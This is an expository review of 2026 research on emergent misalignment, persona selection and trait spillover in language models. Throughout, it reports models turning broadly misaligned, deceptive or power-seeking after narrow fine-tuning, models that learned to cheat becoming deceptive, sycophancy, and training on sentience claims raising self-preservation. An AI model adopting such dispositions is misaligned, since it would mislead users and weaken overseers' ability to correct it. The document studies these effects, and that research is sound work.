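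Nadaf had more success with a different set of weight directions, calculated from the changes that bad training had made. Blocking changes along these directions reduced the model's preference for misaligned answers by 0.541, compared with 0.149 for random directions, though the statistical evidence for this effect is borderline. Blocking them also greatly reduced the model's ability to portray a bad character on request, so misbehaving and portraying someone who misbehaves may depend on some of the same weights.

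None of this shows how the persona signal produces its effects. A single mechanism might turn the signal into every kind of misconduct, or the signal might trigger separate mechanisms for deceit, bad advice and grandiose plans. The behaviours may therefore have little in common besides the signal, as with the imaginary "alarm".

### Why the general lesson may be easier to learn

A model that wrote insecure code and was otherwise unchanged would fit the training data as well as one that misbehaved everywhere. According to Nadaf's summary of *Emergent Misalignment Is Easy, Narrow Misalignment Is Hard* (2026), Soligo and colleagues regard broad misalignment as a solution that training reaches easily.

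The gradients from the earlier examples show how this could happen. Let *g* be a weight that affects advice on every subject, and *m* a weight that affects only medical advice. Suppose that

badness of medical advice = 3*g* + *m*

badness of other advice = 3*g*

Developers train only on bad medical advice, so the weights move along its gradient, which is (3, 1). A change of (3, 1) makes medical advice worse by 3 × 3 + 1 = 10 and other advice worse by 9. To make medical advice worse by 10 and leave other advice alone, training would have to change the weights by (0, 10). That change has length 10, about three times the length of (3, 1), which is √10, or about 3.2. Ordinary training makes the smaller change, and nothing in the data discourages it.

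The example assumes that a general weight with a large effect already exists, and Wang and colleagues have some evidence that it does. They used reinforcement learning to train o3-mini, an OpenAI model that reasons before it answers, on its own answers, rewarding it for being wrong about one subject at a time. In many cases it also became broadly misaligned. A reward is a single number and carries far less information than thousands of written examples, so it seems unlikely to have taught the model a new character in detail. Wang and colleagues suggest that general misalignment is "easy to specify" because the model already has a representation of it. Some of these models referred in their reasoning to having a "bad boy" persona.

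Nadaf found that a model's performance was about seven times as sensitive to moves along persona-related weight directions as to moves along random ones. This contradicts the idea that the general solution is easy to reach because the first stage of training leaves the model free to move in that direction, since small moves would then hardly affect its other performance. If the general solution is easy to reach, the reason is probably that these weights have large effects.

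Betley and colleagues tracked another open model during training and found that learning to write insecure code and becoming misaligned followed somewhat different courses. Models trained on secure and insecure code began to differ in misalignment after about 40 steps, and they seemed to differ in the code they wrote before that. The narrow habit is therefore not merely a by-product of the general change, although the misalignment measure may just have been slower to detect that change.

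### The persona selection model

*The Persona Selection Model* (Marks, Lindsey and Olah, 2026) gives the most developed explanation of why a model can learn a general lesson from narrow training. To predict text by many different people, a model has to learn what sorts of people write what sorts of things, and so it learns to portray a wide range of personas. Post-training then favours one of them, the helpful assistant that users meet.

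On this view, each training example is evidence about who the assistant is. Marks and colleagues describe the model as having a probability distribution over possible personas. Training on an answer raises the probability of personas that would have given it and lowers the probability of the rest. With invented numbers, unrequested insecure code might have the following effect:

| Persona | Probability before training | Chance of putting a flaw in each answer | Probability after 1 flawed answer | Probability after 5 |
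|---|---|---|---|---|
| Helpful and competent | 90% | 1% | 26% | Almost 0% |
| Careless | 9% | 20% | 51% | 1% |
| Malicious | 1% | 80% | 23% | 99% |

To get the last two columns, we multiply each starting probability by the chance of a flaw, once for each answer, and rescale the results to add up to 100 per cent. The malicious persona ends up most probable because it explains why *every* answer has a flaw. If the user asks for the flaw, however, all three personas might supply it 80 per cent of the time. The probabilities would then stay at 90, 9 and 1 per cent, because the answers would be equally likely under each persona. Marks and colleagues explain the control with requested code in this way.

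Narrow training can change a model's broader behavior even when the training data contains nothing bad. A model that learned to use archaic names for birds also answered other questions as if it were living in the nineteenth century, and claimed that the United States had 38 states. No single trait covers both bird names and the number of states, but a person writing in the 1880s would have used those names and given that number. The "toxic persona" feature is also active on quotations from morally questionable characters in ordinary text, as one would expect if bad training selects a character the model already knew.

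The table makes the theory look more definite than it is. Marks and colleagues do not claim that the assistant is a single coherent persona, or that its persona explains everything a model does. The theory is therefore compatible with a model that recommends murder to a bored spouse but refuses to help someone who asks for a weapon, a combination that would be strange in a straightforwardly malicious character. Allowing for such mixed behavior also makes the theory harder to refute.

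A commenter on *The Persona Selection Model* made a similar objection. Most people who write insecure code are merely bad at security, so if the training had left the model's character unchanged, the theory's supporters could have said they expected that too. The table partly supports the objection. If careless programmers left such flaws as regularly as malicious ones, the ratio between the two personas would stay at nine to one however many examples the model saw. A co-author replied that the flaws in the training data look deliberate because there is no apparent reason for them. The commenter answered that real programmers often take such shortcuts. Neither had measured how often careless and malicious people write code of this kind, and until someone does, the theory makes no firm prediction about insecure code. The commenter conceded that the result with bird names is harder to explain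 away.

### Three readings of the broad change

The training may have changed one broad trait, such as a general willingness to do harm. The success of single features and the convergence of different kinds of bad training support this reading. In Nadaf's analysis, models trained on bad medical, financial and sporting advice had shifted in nearly the same direction, with a similarity of 0.90 compared with 0.11 for a random baseline. But a single trait of harmfulness does not explain the nineteenth-century results. It also does not explain why refusals survived, why different features produced different kinds of misconduct, or why models that learned to cheat became deceptive without becoming broadly misaligned.

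These exceptions are easier to explain if the training selected a persona. The model's misconduct would then be a clustered trait, in which deceit, sarcasm and desire for power have separate mechanisms but belong to the same character. This would also explain why Wang and colleagues could reverse the misalignment with a few hundred examples of good behaviour, even examples on unrelated subjects. Restoring a familiar character should take less training than correcting dozens of separate habits.

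The data may also have contained several traits from the start. A wrong answer about medicine can be confident, dismissive and deceptive, and training on it would strengthen each of these traits directly. Language models wrote most of the datasets that produce the effect, so the datasets may share features that nobody intended. Vetter and colleagues found some evidence for this. Training on human-written web pages about villains and domination did not reliably cause misalignment, while training on questions and answers that a model had written from the same material did. But the persona selection model can also explain this result, since a story about a villain is not evidence that the assistant is one.

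The control in which the user requests the flawed code rules out the simplest version of this third reading, in which the traits lie only in the wording of the answers. It does not rule out a subtler version, in which flaws the user didn't request show both deceit and indifference to the user. The reinforcement-learning results are evidence against the subtler version, but they aren't decisive, because o3-mini's wrong answers may also have been its more callous ones. If so, rewarding the errors would also have strengthened callousness, much as Soubki and colleagues describe.

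On balance, the persona explanation fits the widest range of results, though something in the training data probably adds to the effect in some cases. The evidence for a single broad trait of harmfulness is weaker, because most of it would look the same if a persona had activated several traits at once.

Researchers could separate the readings more sharply by inventing a character with an arbitrary combination of traits, as another commenter on the persona selection model proposed. For example, they could train a model on documents about an assistant called John who is cautious about chemistry and fond of semicolons, then train it further on cautious answers about chemistry that contain no semicolons. If the model then used semicolons more often, neither a broad trait nor the later training data could explain the change, because only the character of John would connect the two habits.

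Researchers could test how much of the broad misalignment is taught directly by the training answers. They could have people rate the answers for deceit, contempt and other faults, then build a second dataset that is equally inaccurate but free of those faults. If training on the second dataset didn't produce broad misalignment, the first had probably taught the faults directly. Researchers could also measure harmless traits, such as humour and formality. These should change too if training selected a whole persona, but not if it changed only harmfulness.

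Distinguishing one broad trait from a persona with many traits also calls for studying the model's internals. Researchers could look for a double dissociation between a misaligned model's deceit and its fantasies of power. Finding one would show that the two have partly separate bases, even though the same training produced both. The experiment Nadaf most wants is a search for the persona subspace in a model that has had no post-training. Betley and colleagues have already produced emergent misalignment in such a model, so the effect does not require post-training, but post-training might still have strengthened or reshaped the subspace Nadaf found.

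## Which traits move together when one is trained

Betley and colleagues trained models to behave badly in one way and found that they also behaved badly in others. Hunter and colleagues studied more generally how making a model more cooperative, say, or more confident changes its other traits. They raised 24 traits one at a time and measured all 24 after each change.

The traits come from personality psychology and AI safety, and include agreeableness, narcissism, cooperation, sycophancy, power-seeking, caring about the user and claiming to be sentient. Two of the traits cover parts of the imaginary model's caution. One is how certain or hedged its answers are, and the other is whether it refuses requests to harm someone.

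### How the experiment measured spillover

The experiment used the assistant model Qwen3.5-9B (about 9 billion weights), its base version, and the larger Nemotron-3-Super-120B. Hunter and colleagues tried to raise each trait by four methods: a system prompt, eight examples in the prompt, supervised fine-tuning, and reinforcement learning. They did not use every method on every model, since a base model has no system prompt, but they did 240 runs in total. They excluded the 24 runs in which the intended trait hardly rose. Supervised fine-tuning failed to raise caring about the user in both post-trained models, presumably because those models already scored highly on it.

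Each trait had at least 100 test questions. Another model, GPT-5.6-luna, first judged whether an answer revealed anything about the trait, then scored the answer from 0 to 100.

Poorly chosen questions would create false signs of spillover between traits. Asking whether to forgive a dishonest business partner, for example, tests both agreeableness and punitiveness, so a change in one would look like a change in both. To prevent this, the researchers prepared two reference answers to every question, one high in the intended trait and one low, and scored both for all the other traits. If the two answers differed too much on more than one unintended trait, they removed the question, had a model rewrite it, and kept the version with the least overlap. A question that overlapped with only one other trait could pass this filter, so the questions for some traits may still partly measure another.

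They then converted each score *s* to

ln((*s* + 0.5) / (100.5 − *s*))

which stretches the ends of the scale. A rise from 50 to 60 counts as 0.40, while a rise from 89 to 99 counts as 2.14. Without this step, a trait that started near its maximum would seem hardly to change. The spillover from trait *A* to trait *B* is

(average for *B* after raising *A* − average for *B* before) / σ

where σ is the standard deviation of the converted scores for *B* across all versions of that model. A spillover of 1 therefore means that the average answer moved by one standard deviation.

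### What predicts the side effects

Other traits usually changed much less than the one the researchers had tried to raise. In the median run, the average size of the changes in the other traits was 0.27 times the change in the intended trait. Runs that changed the intended trait more also tended to change the others more.

Hunter and colleagues then tried to predict the side effects of supervised fine-tuning for every pair of traits. They measured success by rank correlation, which is 1 if the predicted order of the effects is entirely right and 0 if it is no better than chance.

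| Forecast based on | Rank correlation with supervised spillover |
|---|---|
| The same fine-tuning on the other two models | 0.71 |
| A system prompt for the same trait | 0.58 |
| The average effect of training other traits | 0.58 |
| Reinforcement learning for the same trait | 0.42 |
| Claude Opus 5.5's best forecasts | About 0.35 |
| Fine-tuning on no trait in particular | 0.34 |
| Correlations between traits in people | About 0.32 |
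| The model's own forecast | 0.24 |
| The effect in the opposite direction | 0.18 |

The models may agree so closely partly because all three learned from the same 50 answers for each trait. If the answers that display narcissism also happen to flatter the user, every model that learns from them may become more sycophantic. But the shared answers can't be the whole explanation, because in reinforcement learning each model writes its own answers, and the side effects in one model still predicted those in the others at 0.63.

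To compare models with people, Claude Opus 5.5 used a summary of known human correlations to make a forecast for each pair of traits. The forecasts did better, at 0.41, for the pairs with the strongest human correlations, but they missed some large effects. For example, training models to be more certain lowered their agreeableness by 2.2, although the human evidence had suggested almost no change.

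### Drift

The third row of the table is a reason for caution about the other rows. One can forecast how training for cooperation will affect honesty by averaging the effects on honesty of training the other traits. This forecast uses no information about cooperation, yet it is as accurate as one made by giving the model a system prompt about cooperation. Hunter and colleagues call this average effect drift.

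In Qwen3.5-9B, drift raised claims to be sentient by 0.72 and compliance with harmful requests by 0.56, and lowered caring about the user by 0.99. The researchers also fine-tuned three copies of each model on answers designed to display no particular trait. This shifted Qwen3.5-9B in the same directions but less, by 0.15, 0.15 and −0.34 respectively.

Qwen3.5-9B seems to drift back towards its base version. Across the 24 traits, its drift correlated at 0.88 with the difference between the base version and the assistant. Part of this could be a general pull towards the middle of each scale, but the correlation was still 0.72 after adjusting for that. A plausible explanation is that almost any further training undoes some of the character that post-training gave the model.

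Drift can make unrelated traits appear connected. If every kind of training makes a model both less caring and more willing to cause harm, the two changes will occur together even if caring and harmlessness have separate bases. *A Calibrated Instrument for Detecting Disposition Drift in Language Models* (2026) reduces this problem by comparing models trained on harmful medical advice with a copy trained on the same amount of correct advice, so that any effect of fine-tuning itself cancels out.

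Timing might also help separate drift from more specific connections. *Cross-Trait Transfer in Subliminal Learning* (2026) examines how a trait passes from one model to another through training data that contains hidden traces of it. Broad changes common to many traits appeared first, and changes specific to the trait came later. If ordinary fine-tuning works the same way, short training runs will mostly show drift.

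### Good traits that raise bad ones

Supervised fine-tuning for cooperation raised compliance with harmful requests by 0.84 and punitiveness by 0.62, averaged over the three models. It also lowered agreeableness and caring about the user by 0.52 each. All four effects were the opposite of those predicted from the human evidence. Training a liking for risk raised compliance by 0.65, which fits the idea that prudence and refusal have something in common.

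Drift probably accounts for much of this. The average supervised run already raised compliance by 0.56 in Qwen3.5-9B. If the other two models drifted by similar amounts, only about 0.28 of the effect of cooperation would be specific to cooperation, and less than 0.1 of the effect of liking risk would be specific to liking risk. The fall in caring after cooperation training would also be smaller than average. This greatly weakens the case that cooperation and harmful compliance are connected inside the model. It makes little difference to a developer, because the model has become more willing to cause harm whatever the reason.

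The largest effect of this kind came from training models to claim that they are sentient, which raised self-preservation by 1.10. According to Hunter and colleagues' summary of *The Consciousness Cluster* (Chua et al., 2026), models induced to claim sentience also made related claims about themselves. They could have learned the connection from stories in which conscious machines resist being switched off, which would fit the persona selection model. More mundanely, some of the training answers about being sentient may also have expressed a wish to continue existing, which the filter would have allowed if self-preservation was the only other trait they displayed.

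### Three factors and the parts of helpfulness

Hunter and colleagues also used factor analysis to look for groups among the traits. For each model, they analysed 73 to 89 altered versions, each with a different trait raised or lowered, or the same trait changed by a different method. A factor here summarises which traits rise and fall together when someone intervenes on a model. This is more relevant to whether traits share a basis than a comparison of different companies' models would be. The researchers first subtracted the average effect of each method, so drift should not dominate the result.

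They left out five traits that concern reasoning, taste or safety behaviour more than personality, including certainty and refusing harmful requests. The factors therefore do not tell us whether a cautious model's hedging and refusals belong together. The other 19 traits formed three factors, which account for about half of the variance:

| Factor | Traits with the highest loadings |
|---|---|
| 1 | Narcissism (0.86), claiming superintelligence (0.85), liking for risk (0.83), power-seeking (0.81), sycophancy (0.73) |
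| 2 | Agreeableness (0.88), caring about the user (0.83), punitiveness (−0.68), caring about animals (0.59) |
| 3 | Honesty and humility (0.92), cooperation (0.78), rule-based ethics (0.75) |

To check whether the same factors appeared in every model, the researchers compared each model's loadings with the average loadings of the other two. The similarity was at least 0.92 in every case. Psychologists conventionally treat two factors as the same at 0.85, and randomly shuffled data rarely exceeded 0.58. The factors replicated well across models, but all three models had the same traits, training answers and judge, and one is the base version of another. The number of factors is less certain. A standard statistical test supported three for both Qwen models and four for Nemotron, but only one or two when the researchers used just the supervised runs that raised a trait.

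The result is evidence against treating helpfulness as one trait. A helpful assistant cares about what the user needs, works with them, and tends to go along with what they say, which becomes sycophancy when it goes too far. These three tendencies load most heavily on three different factors. Each could still load more weakly on the other two, but an intervention that makes a model more sycophantic is more likely to make it narcissistic than caring. Perhaps models that make grand claims about themselves also praise users in the same exaggerated style.

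Training one trait may change another even if the two are separate factors. In *Training language models to be warm can reduce accuracy and increase sycophancy*, Ibrahim, Hafner and Rocher (2026) fine-tuned five models on ordinary answers rewritten in a warmer style. The warm models' error rates were 7.4 percentage points higher than the originals', and 11 points higher when the user stated a false belief. As a control, they fine-tuned three of the models on the same conversations in a cold, concise style. Those models' error rates stayed about the same or fell, so fine-tuning alone does not explain the warm models' extra errors.

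Warmth and sycophancy rose together in these models, but caring and sycophancy belong to different factors in the experiment by Hunter and colleagues. The training answers may explain the difference. Ibrahim and colleagues deliberately included validating language in their warm style, and a model that learns to validate people's feelings may also start to validate their mistakes. Because someone can care about a user without validating either, whether training for warmth also produces sycophancy depends partly on which warm behaviours a developer trains.

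### Why side effects often run only one way

In the supervised runs, training one trait often changed another much more than the reverse. Training honesty and humility lowered narcissism by 0.59, but training narcissism lowered honesty and humility by only 0.08. Training spitefulness raised power-seeking by 0.43, while training power-seeking raised spitefulness by 0.12. We might expect more symmetric effects if the traits in each pair depended on exactly the same basis.

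Across all pairs, the effect of *B* on *A* predicted the effect of *A* on *B* only weakly for supervised fine-tuning (0.18) and much better for reinforcement learning (0.56). These figures exclude cases in which a trait had little room to change because it was already near the end of its scale.

The earlier gradient argument would explain the difference between the methods, because reinforcement learning used the judge's score for the trait as both the reward and the test, while supervised fine-tuning trained the model to imitate example answers. Step size is a less promising explanation, because the learning rates were similar on the Qwen models, where supervised training made about seven updates to the weights and reinforcement learning made up to 15.

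Drift could then break the symmetry even between traits that are connected. Suppose *a* and *b* are the gradients of two traits, and that supervised training also pushes the weights in a direction *c* that is the same for every set of answers. With a step size of η,

change in *B* when training *A* ≈ η(*a* · *b* + *c* · *b*)

change in *A* when training *B* ≈ η(*a* · *b* + *c* · *a*)

The connection between the traits adds the same amount to both effects, but drift adds a different amount to each. Suppose the connection is worth 0.3, and drift lowers *B* by 0.9 and raises *A* by 0.6. Then training *A* lowers *B* by 0.6 (0.3 − 0.9), while training *B* raises *A* by 0.9 (0.3 + 0.6). The effects have opposite signs even though the connection is positive and symmetrical.

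This explanation is an inference from the mathematics, and Hunter and colleagues did not test it. If it is correct, supervised spillover should become more symmetrical after one subtracts each trait's drift.

Work on other kinds of training fits the idea that the training answers matter. Siboni and Rostami (2026), in *A helps B while B hurts A*, fine-tuned models on mixtures of eight types of task, such as writing definitions and answering questions that require several steps of reasoning. Training on definitions improved the multi-step answers by 5.3 percentage points, while training on multi-step questions made definitions slightly worse. Across pairs of tasks, the effect of the first on the second had a correlation of only about 0.3 with the effect of the second on the first, but the whole pattern of effects had a correlation of 0.88 between two families of models. Siboni and Rostami conclude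 that transfer is a property of the data. They studied skills rather than traits, but found the same combination of one-way effects and agreement between models.

Gradients can also predict one-way effects if researchers compute them from the actual training data. *Shifting the Gradient* (2026) does this for a method that uses activation directions during fine-tuning to keep a model from acquiring bad traits. The direction for "evil" protected models against both evil and sycophancy, but the direction for sycophancy protected only against sycophancy. The cosines between the training gradients and the trait directions showed the same asymmetry before training began.

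Since so much depends on the training answers, symmetry is a poor test for a shared basis.

### When the method changes the pattern

If exactly the same weights produced caring and agreeableness, we would expect the two traits to move together whether someone raised one with a prompt, a set of examples or a reward. The side effects of different methods only partly resemble one another. Supervised fine-tuning agreed with reinforcement learning at 0.42. Examples in the prompt predicted its effects at 0.67 in the base version of Qwen3.5-9B, but at only 0.16 in the assistant version.

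Some of this disagreement must be noise, because Hunter and colleagues ran each combination of trait, method and model only once. They can't say how much the results would change with a different random seed. But noise doesn't explain why results from the same method on different models agree more than results from different methods on the same model.

Training and prompting may also produce different versions of the same trait. *Side Effects of Character Training*, an anonymous draft, describes a small model that developers had trained to play 11 characters. The version trained to be sarcastic scored higher for misalignment than the version trained to be misaligned. When the researchers prompted the original model to be sarcastic, the link between sarcasm and misalignment disappeared. The models acting as judges treated the prompted sarcasm as an obvious performance and found the trained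 sarcasm more harmful. A draft about one small model is weak evidence, but it suggests why a trait's name may be a poor guide to what will change along with it.

If two traits move together under one method but not another, that therefore counts against the simple claim that they have one basis and nothing else, but they could still have something in common. In the alarm example, training could change one of the separate weights, while a prompt might raise the shared signal. The best candidates for a shared basis are traits that move together under several methods, after allowing for drift.

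The persona selection model can account for these differences only with an added assumption. An instruction to be cooperative may be evidence to the language model of what its operator wants, while 50 cooperative answers may be evidence of what sort of character it is. Hunter and colleagues think the theory points in the right direction but note that it does not explain the effect of the method.

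They also checked whether the trait groups they had found in behaviour appeared in a model's activations. In an earlier version of the experiment, they fine-tuned 24 copies of Qwen3-8B-Base on different traits and measured how each copy's activations had shifted on 50 neutral prompts. All 276 pairs of shifts had positive cosine similarities, mostly because every copy had shifted along one shared direction. After the researchers removed this direction, traits that were opposites in behaviour were no more opposed in the activations than random pairs. Only one of that version's six factors, empathy, appeared in the activations more clearly than chance would explain.

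Neutral prompts may not activate the mechanisms behind a trait, so this measurement could have missed an internal basis for the factors. But if a behavioural factor corresponded to a single internal quantity, some sign of it should probably have appeared. The three later factors may usefully summarise how traits change without corresponding to three things inside the model.

The main difficulty remains that Claude Sonnet 4.6 wrote most of the training answers. In a separate test, Hunter and colleagues trained a Llama model on answers that other models had written with no instructions about character. Llama's traits moved towards the writer's for two of the writers, with correlations of 0.90 and 0.71, but a third had no reliable effect. Some spillover may therefore come from the writer's character rather than from the trained trait.

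Errors by the judge are a smaller worry. A second automated judge scored 1,200 of the answers and agreed well with the first, at 0.92 overall and 0.69 for the trait with the lowest agreement. Both judges could still make the same mistakes, and people checked only a few examples.

### Connecting two unrelated habits

Training can also connect traits that were not connected before. In *Behavioral Couplings*, Hahm, Jin and colleagues (2026) ran an experiment much like the one proposed with John, the assistant who is cautious about chemistry and fond of semicolons. They wrote 1,000 documents about an invented character with two unrelated habits and trained a model to predict the text. One character, Acaciawl, loves owls and acacia trees. Another, Ducky, explains science in the style of a rubber duck and urges people to give up their human friends.

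After this training, the models showed little or no sign of either habit. The researchers then fine-tuned them on questions and answers that displayed only one habit, such as naming the owl as a favourite animal. The other habit appeared in 23 to 93 per cent of answers to relevant questions, depending on the character and the model. It never appeared in models that had not been trained on the documents. Fine-tuning on a different favourite animal, such as a cat or an eagle, led the models to express a love of acacias in at most 9 per cent of answers.

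Liking owls and liking acacias are clearly not tracks of one trait, but training one preference raised the other. The documents made the connection unusually explicit by presenting each preference as a sign of the other. Ordinary text is probably less explicit, so connections between real traits may be weaker.

Even these connections did not always run both ways. Training a love of acacias brought out the love of owls every time, but teaching a model to discourage friendships never made it talk like a duck. Hahm and colleagues suggest that the training answers about friendship, written in a normal style, may have taught the model not to use the duck's voice. They have not tested this, but it is another way training answers could make a connection run in only one direction.

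Steering the model towards owls also made it prefer acacias, even after the researchers removed the part of the owl direction that overlapped with the acacia direction. Comparing the two directions would therefore miss this connection between the habits. At the most effective settings, the untargeted habit appeared in 60 to 80 per cent of answers across the three characters.

Finally, the researchers trained models that had read the documents to stop expressing a love of acacias in their answers, and then fine-tuned them on the love of owls. The models learned the love of owls as before, but no longer showed any love of acacias. The first round of training might have hidden the love of acacias without removing it. Even so, a model can acquire one habit without showing the other, which suggests that the two have at least partly separate bases and that the character of Acaciawl connects them.

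## Trait structure across different models

Hahm and colleagues built a connection between two habits into a single model. Researchers can also compare existing released models to see whether those that score well on one trait tend to score well on others. Psychologists found most of the broad human traits by comparing people in this way. The strongest published claim that good behaviour in models is a single trait comes from this method.

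### One factor among 24 models

Petrova and Burden used 904 scenarios to test what models do when good behaviour has a downside. The scenarios cover 37 behaviours, such as protecting privacy, expressing uncertainty and accepting correction. In one, the model has pointed out flaws in a business plan, and the user presses it to back down by claiming experience at a startup accelerator. Claude Opus 4.5 scored each conversation from 1 (the model did exactly what the scenario was designed to detect) to 5 (it handled the situation perfectly). On a sample of 50 conversations, these scores correlated at 0.84 with the average scores of human raters, although Claude and the raters often cited different faults.

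Petrova and Burden correlated the behaviour scores across the 24 models and found that 95 per cent of the correlations were positive, with a mean of 0.54. They then used principal component analysis, a close relative of factor analysis. Its first component is the weighted sum of the scores that captures the most variance, and each later component captures the most remaining variance while being uncorrelated with the earlier ones. The first component accounted for 60.2 per cent of the variance and the second for only 7.8 per cent. In random data of the same size, the first component would rarely account for more than about 14 per cent.

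The mean correlation between behaviours, 0.54, is more than twice what Hartshorne and May found between different tests of children's honesty. Some of the difference arises because each behaviour's score is averaged over about 24 scenarios. Even so, a model that did well on one behaviour usually did well on the rest.

Self-preservation was the only behaviour with a negative loading on the first component (−0.113). Petrova and Burden take this to mean that better-aligned models are less inclined to preserve themselves. But a high score on their scale means that a model handled a scenario well, so if they scored self-preservation like the other behaviours, a negative loading would mean that better-aligned models handled it slightly worse. The loading is too small to support either interpretation. It corresponds to about 1 per cent of the variance, and with 24 models, a correlation has to reach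 about 0.4 in either direction before chance becomes an unlikely explanation. The self-preservation scores may have been unrelated to the others.

The small number of models also limits the main result, because each of the 666 correlations between pairs of behaviours is based on 24 data points. If the true correlation between two behaviours were 0.54, a sample of this size could easily give an estimate anywhere from 0.17 to 0.77. The analysis could therefore have missed narrower factors beneath the general one. Petrova and Burden acknowledge that they had too few models for the standard checks on whether a sample suits factor analysis, and they call for a replication with more models.

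The 24 models are also not independent of one another, because they come from only nine developers. The three Claude models ranked first, second and fourth overall, and the three Mistral models took the last three places, so the study is to some extent a comparison of nine developers.

### Capability and developers' effort

Models that scored higher on the general factor also tended to be more capable. In the 19 models Petrova and Burden could check, the factor correlated at 0.72 with the Epoch Capabilities Index, which combines results from many tests of ability. At that correlation, capability would account for about 52 per cent of the variation in the factor, but with so few models the true figure could be anywhere from about 16 to 78 per cent.

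Among equally capable models, the mean correlation between behaviours would fall from 0.54 to about 0.36 if every behaviour followed the general factor equally closely and capability were related to behaviour only through that factor. A correlation of 0.36 is still appreciable, but it is much weaker evidence for a general trait of good character.

Capability could raise the scores fairly directly, because a model has to notice a problem before it can handle it well. A weak model might abandon its criticism of a business plan because it cannot tell a good argument from an irrelevant credential. Petrova and Burden cite earlier work showing that many safety tests largely track capability, which lets developers present ordinary technical progress as progress on safety. They also cite the MASK benchmark, which measures a model's honesty separately from its accuracy and shows no correlation between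 honesty and capability. Capability may therefore confound the scores for some kinds of good behaviour more than others.

Differences between developers could explain much of what remains. Suppose a developer's overall effort accounts for 54 per cent of the variance in each of 37 behaviours, and unrelated details of training account for the rest. Every pair of behaviours would then correlate at 0.54, and the first component would explain about 55 per cent of the variance, close to the published figure. This could happen even if each behaviour had a separate mechanism in every model.

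Petrova and Burden recognise that developers may have applied similar training to many behaviours at once, but they suggest that training one property may improve others, and that a model's general score might predict behaviour nobody has tested. The second suggestion is more plausible, because a developer who has been careful about 37 behaviours has probably been careful about a 38th, at least if developers commonly think about it. But comparing finished models cannot show how retraining one would change it. Hunter and colleagues trained traits one at a time and found three factors instead of one.

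Developers also seem to be aiming for much the same character. In *Same Voice, Different Lab*, Krishna, Chadalavada and Jo (2026) tested nine models from different companies on 144 traits. In each test, a model was told to adopt one of two traits of its choice, and a judge model inferred the choice from its answer. After 10,256 tests per model, they ranked each model's traits using Elo scores, which are also used to rank chess players. The correlation between two models' rankings averaged 0.76. "Structured" ranked first for six of the nine models, and "sycophantic" ranked in the bottom 15 for all nine.

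The models disagreed most about traits in the middle of the ranking, such as "poetic" and "playful". This is partly inevitable, because a trait's average rank can be near the top only if nearly every model ranks it there. Still, Krishna and colleagues give good reasons to expect models to converge. Developers train on similar text, recruit from overlapping pools of annotators and work under similar safety constraints. If all their models share a trait as a result, such as being methodical, it will barely show up in a factor analysis.

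### A map of 240 traits inside single models

Differences between companies cannot affect a map of the traits inside one model. *The Assistant Axis* (Lu, Gallagher and colleagues, 2026) maps the traits inside each of three open models: Gemma 2 27B, Qwen 3 32B and Llama 3.3 70B.

The researchers worked with Claude Sonnet 4 to list 240 traits, from "methodical" to "acerbic". For each trait, they used five pairs of instructions, one telling the model under study to show the trait and the other to do the opposite. The model answered a wide range of questions under both, such as how it views people who take credit for others' work. A judge scored how strongly each answer showed the trait, and the researchers kept only traits for which the paired instructions made a large difference. Each trait's direction, or trait vector, is the difference between the model's average activations under the two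 kinds of instruction.

Principal component analysis of these vectors shows how many dimensions the map needs. Four were enough to account for 70 per cent of the variance among the vectors in Gemma and Qwen, and seven in Llama. If the 240 vectors had been equally long and all perpendicular, it would have taken about 168. The three largest dimensions were broadly similar in the three models:

| Dimension | Typical traits at one end | Typical traits at the other | Lowest correlation between two models |
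|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Calm, methodical, conscientious | Impulsive, mercurial, flippant | 0.81 |
| 2 | Literal, grounded, understated | Metaphorical, dramatic, artistic | 0.70 |
| 3 | Empathetic, forgiving, accommodating | Erudite, specialised, esoteric | 0.72 |

The first dimension combines traits from conscientiousness, agreeableness and low neuroticism, and so resembles the broader human factor called stability. It also separates the traits we expect of an assistant from those that developers discourage.

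Lu and colleagues found a similar contrast when they mapped 275 roles, such as consultant, bard and ghost. The models' usual assistant character lay close to one end of the main dimension. When they steered models away from that end, the models more readily took on other identities, sometimes claiming a human name and past. How far a model is in its assistant character therefore seems to be a real internal quantity that affects its behavior.

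The trait map is harder to interpret. It measures variance among the 240 vectors, so it depends on which words are on the list. Adding 60 near-synonyms of "calm" would make the first dimension larger without changing the model. The dimensions may also capture only a small part of what the model is doing. Lu and colleagues checked this for the map of roles, whose dimensions accounted for 19 to 34 per cent of the variation in activations during ordinary conversations.

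The vectors also come from traits the model was told to portray. They may reflect what the model has learned about calm people, who in most writing are also methodical, without revealing why its own answers are usually calm. One result for the roles supports this interpretation. When Lu and colleagues ran the same answers through the base version of Gemma, which has had no post-training, the main dimensions were almost the same, so the model had probably learned them from its original training text.

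Finally, nearly all the traits on the list are broad. The list has no entries for narrow behaviors such as declining requests about explosives or asking before deleting files, so the map cannot show whether the tracks of the cautious model's caution lie close together.

### What questionnaires measure

It takes much less work to give models the questionnaires that psychologists give to people. Tosato, Helbling and colleagues tested how steady the answers are in *Persistent Instability in LLM's Personality Measurements*. Using a framework called PERSIST, they gave 25 open models a Big Five questionnaire and one on manipulativeness, narcissism and callousness. They asked the questions in 250 different orders and, in most of the experiments, removed the randomness from the models' choice of words.

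The answers still changed with the order. Larger models were more consistent, but even for those with more than 400 billion weights, the answers to a single question had a standard deviation above 0.3 on a five-point scale. Rewording the questions made the larger models less consistent. Letting a model reason before it answered also reduced consistency in most cases, apparently because the model reached different justifications on different runs. Questions rewritten to suit language models produced about as much variation as the originals.

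The order of the questions mattered only when earlier questions and answers stayed in the conversation. Changing the order therefore changed the stimulus, and a stable disposition can produce different responses to different stimuli. Averaging answers should also make trait scores steadier than single answers, as it does for people, though less so if the answers influence one another. Tosato and colleagues suggest that current models may lack the foundations for consistent behaviour, but they measured only the models' self-reports.

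In *An LLM-Native Psychometric Instrument Reveals a Self-Report–Behavior Gap Across 25 Models*, Contreras (2026) used 300 questions about things that models do, such as refusing unnecessarily or adding disclaimers. He asked each one 30 times in fresh conversations, and the scores hardly changed from one set of runs to another. The answers formed five factors that held up well in repeated analyses: responsiveness, deference, guardedness, boldness and verbosity. None of them had a statistically reliable correlation with any of the Big Five personality traits.

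Contreras then compared the scores with behaviour. The 25 models answered 20 everyday requests, and 151 people and three judge models rated the answers for the same five qualities. The human and judge-model ratings agreed fairly well, with an average correlation of 0.51, but the models' descriptions of themselves correlated with the human ratings at only 0.09.

Human raters and judge models agreed more about guardedness, which covers refusing ambiguous requests and general caution, than about any other quality (0.63), so the models clearly differed in observable ways. But these ratings had a correlation of −0.14 with the models' own descriptions. Llama 4 Maverick was slightly less guarded than the average model according to its own answers, while human raters placed it almost two standard deviations above average. Only verbosity showed a sizeable correlation between ratings and self-descriptions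 (0.40), and with 25 models this could also be chance.

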